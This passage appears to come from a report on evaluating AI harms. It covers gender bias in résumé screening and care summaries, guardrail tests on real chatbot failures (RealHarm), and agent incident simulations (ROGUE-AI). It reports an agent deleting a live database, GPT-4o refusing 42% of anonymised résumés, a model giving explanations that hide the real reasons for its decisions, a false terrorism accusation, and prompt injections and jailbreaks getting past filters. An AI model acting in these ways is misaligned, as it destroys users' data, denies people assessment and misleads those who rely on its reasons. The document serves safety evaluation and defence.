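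Statistical tests can also miss an important error in one person's record. BART added a sentence to one woman's summary saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but did not add it to the man's. The word "unwise" appeared 12 times for women and five times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The sentence could still influence a social worker's view of that woman. A team should therefore count words and also read the pairs that differ most.

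The study covers short records from one authority and small models from 2024. Llama 3 might show more gender bias elsewhere, as it did in a study of Wikipedia summaries that Rickman cites. A similar test on about 400 invented care notes gave the same contrast between Gemma and Llama 3, so the contrast is less likely to be due to chance.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health* reasonably concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. But it describes Gemma as turning women's physical problems into emotional ones. In Rickman's word counts, BART, not Gemma, used "emotional" more for women, while Gemma's main fault was vagueness.

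*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias found it (93.7%). This figure does not show how many medical products are biased, because researchers may be more likely to test where they expect a problem and to publish when they find one.

### Removing names and asking for fairness

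Hoffstedde and colleagues tested an obvious safeguard for a résumé screener, a filter that replaced every applicant's name with a label. The advantage for women had been 0.139 points with names present, and the filter reduced it by 0.135 points. But the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so the filter made them identical. The test shows that the filter caught the names, but it gives little evidence about how well the filter works when résumés reveal gender in other ways.

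In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 variants of 100 résumés for Singapore. The variants had no names but listed different languages, hobbies and voluntary work. Models could still infer gender from hobbies and activities. An employer could remove those too, but might lose relevant information, such as experience of leading a team.

The filter also caused a new failure, as GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the résumés once a label had replaced the name. If an employer's software treated a refusal as a rejection, it would turn away applicants whom the model had never assessed. Care summaries are even harder to anonymise, because pronouns appear throughout the text and a person's sex can matter medically.

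Telling the model to be fair is easier but less reliable. When Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to ignore names and gender completely, the average advantage for women fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Gerszberg and colleagues added a line about diversity and fairness, which did not consistently reduce bias either. When they also asked for reasons, the models became up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

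Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, one of which explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups. All four worked well in simple tests but poorly when the tests included realistic details. A builder could therefore add an instruction, see the gap disappear in a simple test and release a product that still discriminates.

### Changing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They compared the average activations for texts about men and texts about women. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents gender. During screening, the software moves each activation to the midpoint along that direction and leaves everything else alone:

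v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation and u is the gender direction, scaled to length one. v · u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the average positions for men and women. If the averages are 1 and 3, then b is 2, and an activation at 3.4 moves to 2. The researchers did this for both gender and race in every layer of the model.

With this edit, the gaps in interview rates were usually under one percentage point and always below 2.5, even with realistic details. The edit also reduced racial bias when a college was the only clue to a candidate's race, where removing names would not help. The researchers found the directions using a separate set of artificial texts, so the method seems to carry over to new material.

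The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this increase seems too large for that. The edit may also have made the model more lenient, which would matter to an employer with only ten interview slots.

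The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a business that uses GPT or Claude through an API cannot apply it unless the developer offers it. Karvonen and Marks tested the method only on interview decisions, so they have not shown that it would stop a care summary from leaving out a woman's illness.

### Human review and monitoring

The evidence on human review is mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching by hand, automated matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the automated ones, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Kaya works for the Danish job site Jobindex.

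People may do much worse when they start from a machine's recommendation. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés using simulated AI that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. The experiment tested racial bias, but a reviewer who sees one résumé and one score has no easy way to spot gender bias either. Reviewers might do better if they recorded their own judgement before seeing the score.

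Reading the model's explanation is unlikely to reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. None of its explanations mentioned either trait. In one example, it gave two explanations that would each look reasonable on their own. It accepted a Black woman for her technical skills and leadership, and rejected a White man with the same résumé for his military background and outdated format.

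Monitoring after release has the least direct evidence, since none of these researchers tested whether it reduces discrimination. The case for it is that updating a model can change the gender gap. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models went from favouring men to showing no clear gap over three generations. An employer whose supplier updates the model should therefore repeat its paired tests before relying on the old results.

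The employer should also track real selection rates, because invented pairs may not resemble the people who apply. To do this, it needs to know applicants' gender, which it can store separately from the model's input. Most vacancies attract too few people for a reliable ratio, so the employer would have to combine data from many vacancies, and a gap could then reflect differences between jobs. For care summaries, an authority could swap the gender in a sample of new records each month and compare the resulting summaries.

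### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Its risk-management rules require providers to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep doing so throughout the system's life. Kitahara and Yamaguchi list further duties, including data governance, transparency and human oversight.

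So many published studies have tested résumé screeners for gender bias that a provider could hardly call it unforeseeable. OpenAI's analysis of Codex listed hidden bias against job applicants as a possible harm as early as 2022. It is harder to show that the provider tested the product in realistic conditions and acted on the results.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for recruitment systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Providers should check which date is in force before making plans. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023.

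The best-known US court case concerns hiring software in general. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. Gao and colleagues say the claims also cover women, but the news reports mention only race, age and disability.

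Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). They include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). The ruling does not decide whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

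## RealHarm: would common guardrails have stopped real failures?

Past failures are an obvious source of what-if questions. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 68 conversations in which a chatbot had failed in public use, and tested whether common guardrails would have caught the failures. Tessa's failure is among those the paper reviews.

All four researchers worked at Giskard, a company that tests AI products. By April 2026, Giskard was also selling its own guardrail, which it advertised as an improvement on "traditional" ones. A finding that existing guardrails fall short helps sell such a product. However, the researchers published their data, code and detailed results, so others can check the work.

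### How 700 incidents became 68 conversations

The team reviewed more than 700 incidents, mainly from the AI Incident Database, which Farsight also searches. It kept only failures of products that converse in text, and only if much of the conversation was public and there was credible evidence that it was real. The failure also had to be potentially harmful to the organisation running the product. The team excluded failures found only in research.

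These rules exclude several cases like those in the earlier sections. A résumé screener that ranks women lower produces no conversation to publish, and security researchers found EchoLeak, which has no known victims.

The team made a corrected version of each conversation by having GPT-4o draft better replies, which people then edited. The user's messages stayed the same. Of the 68 original conversations, 64 are in English.

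RealHarm also classifies each incident by its most serious consequence for the business. The consequence was damage to reputation in 87% of cases, legal liability in 11% and financial loss in 2%. The Tessa incident therefore counts as damage to NEDA's reputation, and the figures leave out the danger to people with eating disorders.

### Ten kinds of hazard

| Hazard | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
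| Misinformation and fabrication | Inventing facts or citations | 33% |
| Interaction disconnect | Losing track of the conversation | 12% |
| Operational disruption | A user makes the chatbot break its rules, for instance by prompt injection | 10% |
| Brand-damaging conduct | Criticising the company's own products | 9% |
| Unsettling interaction | Aggressive or overly personal replies | 9% |
| Bias and discrimination | Repeating stereotypes | 8% |
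| Criminal conduct | Encouraging fraud | 7% |
| Violence and toxicity | Endorsing violence | 7% |
| Vulnerable individual misguidance | Encouraging self-harm or missing signs of danger | 5% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | Not given |

The published shares are probably shares of all labels rather than of conversations, because they add up to 100% even though a conversation can have several labels. False information is more than three times as common as operational disruption, about four times as common as discrimination and nearly seven times as common as misguidance of vulnerable people.

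RealHarm's categories only partly match the three failures. Operational disruption covers users attacking the chatbot, so it excludes an instruction planted in an email from someone else. The bias category covers openly prejudiced replies, such as Microsoft's Tay telling a user that the Holocaust "was made up". It cannot cover a gender gap that shows up only across thousands of résumés.

### What the guardrails caught

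The researchers ran ten moderation systems on both versions of every conversation. An ideal system would flag all 68 originals and none of the corrected versions. For systems that can read only one message at a time, a single flagged message counted as a detection. If a system had a separate detector for prompt injection, its alerts counted too.

For comparison, the researchers gave three general-purpose models the list of hazards and asked them to judge each conversation as a whole.

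| System | Failures flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions wrongly flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Azure AI Content Safety with Prompt Shields | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
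| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |

The counts in RealHarm are more reliable than its percentages. RealHarm gives LLM Guard a "false positive rate" of 40%, but that is the share of its 87 alarms that were false. The term usually means the share of harmless conversations that a system flags, which is 35 of 68, or 51%. The other systems' rates have the same error.

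The method also overstates the performance of filters that check single messages. RealHarm counted an alert on the user's message as a detection in the original conversations, but ignored such alerts in the corrected versions, where the user's wording was the same. A filter that reacted only to a rude user could therefore score a detection without a false alarm.

The general-purpose models did best, but they had an advantage because they received the same categories the researchers had used to label the conversations, and because GPT-4o had drafted the corrected replies. They are also slower and cost more to run. The result still suggests that a guardrail works better when it is given the rules and the whole conversation.

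### A false accusation in ordinary words

One of the conversations shows how hard it can be for a content filter to catch a harmful answer. A user asked Meta's chatbot BlenderBot who is a terrorist. It named the Dutch politician Maria Renske Schaake and attributed the accusation to several governments and international organisations. When the user asked who she was, it correctly described her political career.

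The reply contains no insult, threat or dangerous instruction. The same sentence about a convicted terrorist would be acceptable, so a filter can detect the failure only if it has access to the facts. Checking the reply against reliable sources would be more likely to catch it.

A filter may also not account for an organisation's rules. A daily calorie limit is ordinary text unless the filter takes into account that the chatbot belongs to an eating-disorder charity. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured this problem in the legal profession. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail caught only 18% to 32% of the requests and conversations that were unsafe under the rules of the American Bar Association and the California and Florida bars.

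### Have newer guardrails improved?

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who had no guardrail to sell, tested 33 guardrails from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. The best caught 93% to 95% of harmful requests and 94% to 96% of harmful replies. Most of these wrongly flagged less than 2% of harmless text.

The tests are too different for these much better results to show progress since RealHarm. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, long conversations and real traffic, and did not test whether a system could tell true claims from false ones. Their results show that good filters recognise plainly harmful text, but such text was only a small part of what went wrong in RealHarm.

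Their results on attacks are more mixed. PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections with almost no false alarms, though adapted attacks sometimes got past it in the AutoDojo tests. Lakera caught 95.3% of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model ignore its rules, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style.

Developers' own figures from live use can look even better. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that its guardrail blocked under 1% of acceptable requests and let through under 2% of unacceptable ones. Those figures cover only users who misuse the product directly or go off topic.

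Agents are harder to protect. On the 580 scenarios in *GuardianAgentBench*, a guardrail corrected 19.9% of failures and wrongly interfered in 0.5% of the cases that had gone well. The stronger models failed mostly by not making a required tool call. That may explain the low correction rate, since a guardrail that checks proposed actions has nothing to check when the agent proposes none.

### Rebuilding real incidents for agents

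The closest successor to RealHarm is ROGUE-AI. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to collect 253 incident reports and rebuild 96 of the incidents as simulations. Nearly every simulation has a control version that omits only the reported cause.

For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in 2025. In the simulation, the project's software tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes the records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. Across all the incidents, agents built on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% of control runs.

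The researchers then added defences taken from the incident reports or from the companies' fixes. These are the totals for the five models:

| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs after adapting the test to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tools, such as allowlists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
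| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The defences ran on different incidents, so small differences between the rows mean little. One model completed fewer tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any defence (94 of 234, or 40%). The simulated user approved only what the task called for, so the test shows how confirmation performs under ideal conditions. Many products may have no such defences. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented guardrails for 9 of 30 deployed agents.

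Prompt injection filters would have missed most of the real harm. Of the 72 incidents that hurt someone outside a test, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The agents were usually doing their task and overlooked an ordinary danger, such as the shared database.

A specific warning helped more than a general rule. Wang and colleagues selected simulations in which the models nearly always caused harm. After each tool result, they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, and the other models in up to 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the models caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs. But someone has to identify the hazard before writing the warning, for example in a what-if session.

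### What incident collections leave out

RealHarm cannot show how often guardrails prevent harm, because a bad reply that a filter blocks usually leads to no screenshot or news story. All 68 failures got past whatever controls the products had, so they were hard cases for those controls. A guardrail that catches half of them might catch a much larger share of all bad replies. The tested systems also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced many of them.

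Later collections have the same gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and similar systems. For 390 of them, the sources do not describe how any control performed. The researchers warn against using their counts as failure rates, partly because the counts depend on who publishes. In their main group of 336 records, 75 came from a single security research website. Excluding those raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%. The researchers' employer sells security for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

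According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident enters a database only if someone recognises that AI caused the harm and reports it, and the database picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. Sudden, dramatic failures that affect an English-speaking consumer easily meet these conditions. Cases of algorithmic bias often need a lawsuit or an academic study to become visible.

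Harm that builds up slowly is also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI describe that kind of dependence. RealHarm's 5% share for vulnerable people may therefore be too low, and it is no reason for a team to put self-harm at the bottom of its list.

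Reports can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, and sources contradicted two more. In one of those two, the headline was that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

### Using past failures to choose scenarios

Past incidents are still useful because they are hard to dismiss as far-fetched. The debt charity could adapt the BlenderBot case by asking what happens if its assistant falsely calls a named lender a fraud. Air Canada's chatbot made false claims about a discount, and a customer paid too much. The charity could similarly ask what happens if its assistant wrongly tells a visitor that a debt will be written off.

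The team could also pair each failure with a corrected version, as RealHarm does, and run both through its filters to see which failures they miss and which corrected versions they block by mistake. RealHarm has only 68 pairs, so it is better for finding weaknesses than for ranking products. Le Jeune and colleagues advise against treating it as a quantitative benchmark.

A list made only from past incidents will miss new failures. ROGUE-AI included simulations of 12 published prompt injection attacks on real products, including EchoLeak. The five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs of these simulations. But in the same year, Cato's researchers found three new ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. A team that tested its product only against EchoLeak could easily have concluded that the product was safe.

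Even a large set of examples does not include every type of harmful content. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail trained on about 200,000 records. Within three months of its release, live traffic revealed three types of harmful content it did not cover, including help with gambling.

Le Jeune and colleagues therefore recommend combining evidence from past incidents with frameworks that start from principles. STPA is one such framework. If the charity lets its assistant change appointments, the team may find no similar incident to learn from, but it can still ask what happens if the assistant cancels the appointment of someone who is due to lose their home the next day.
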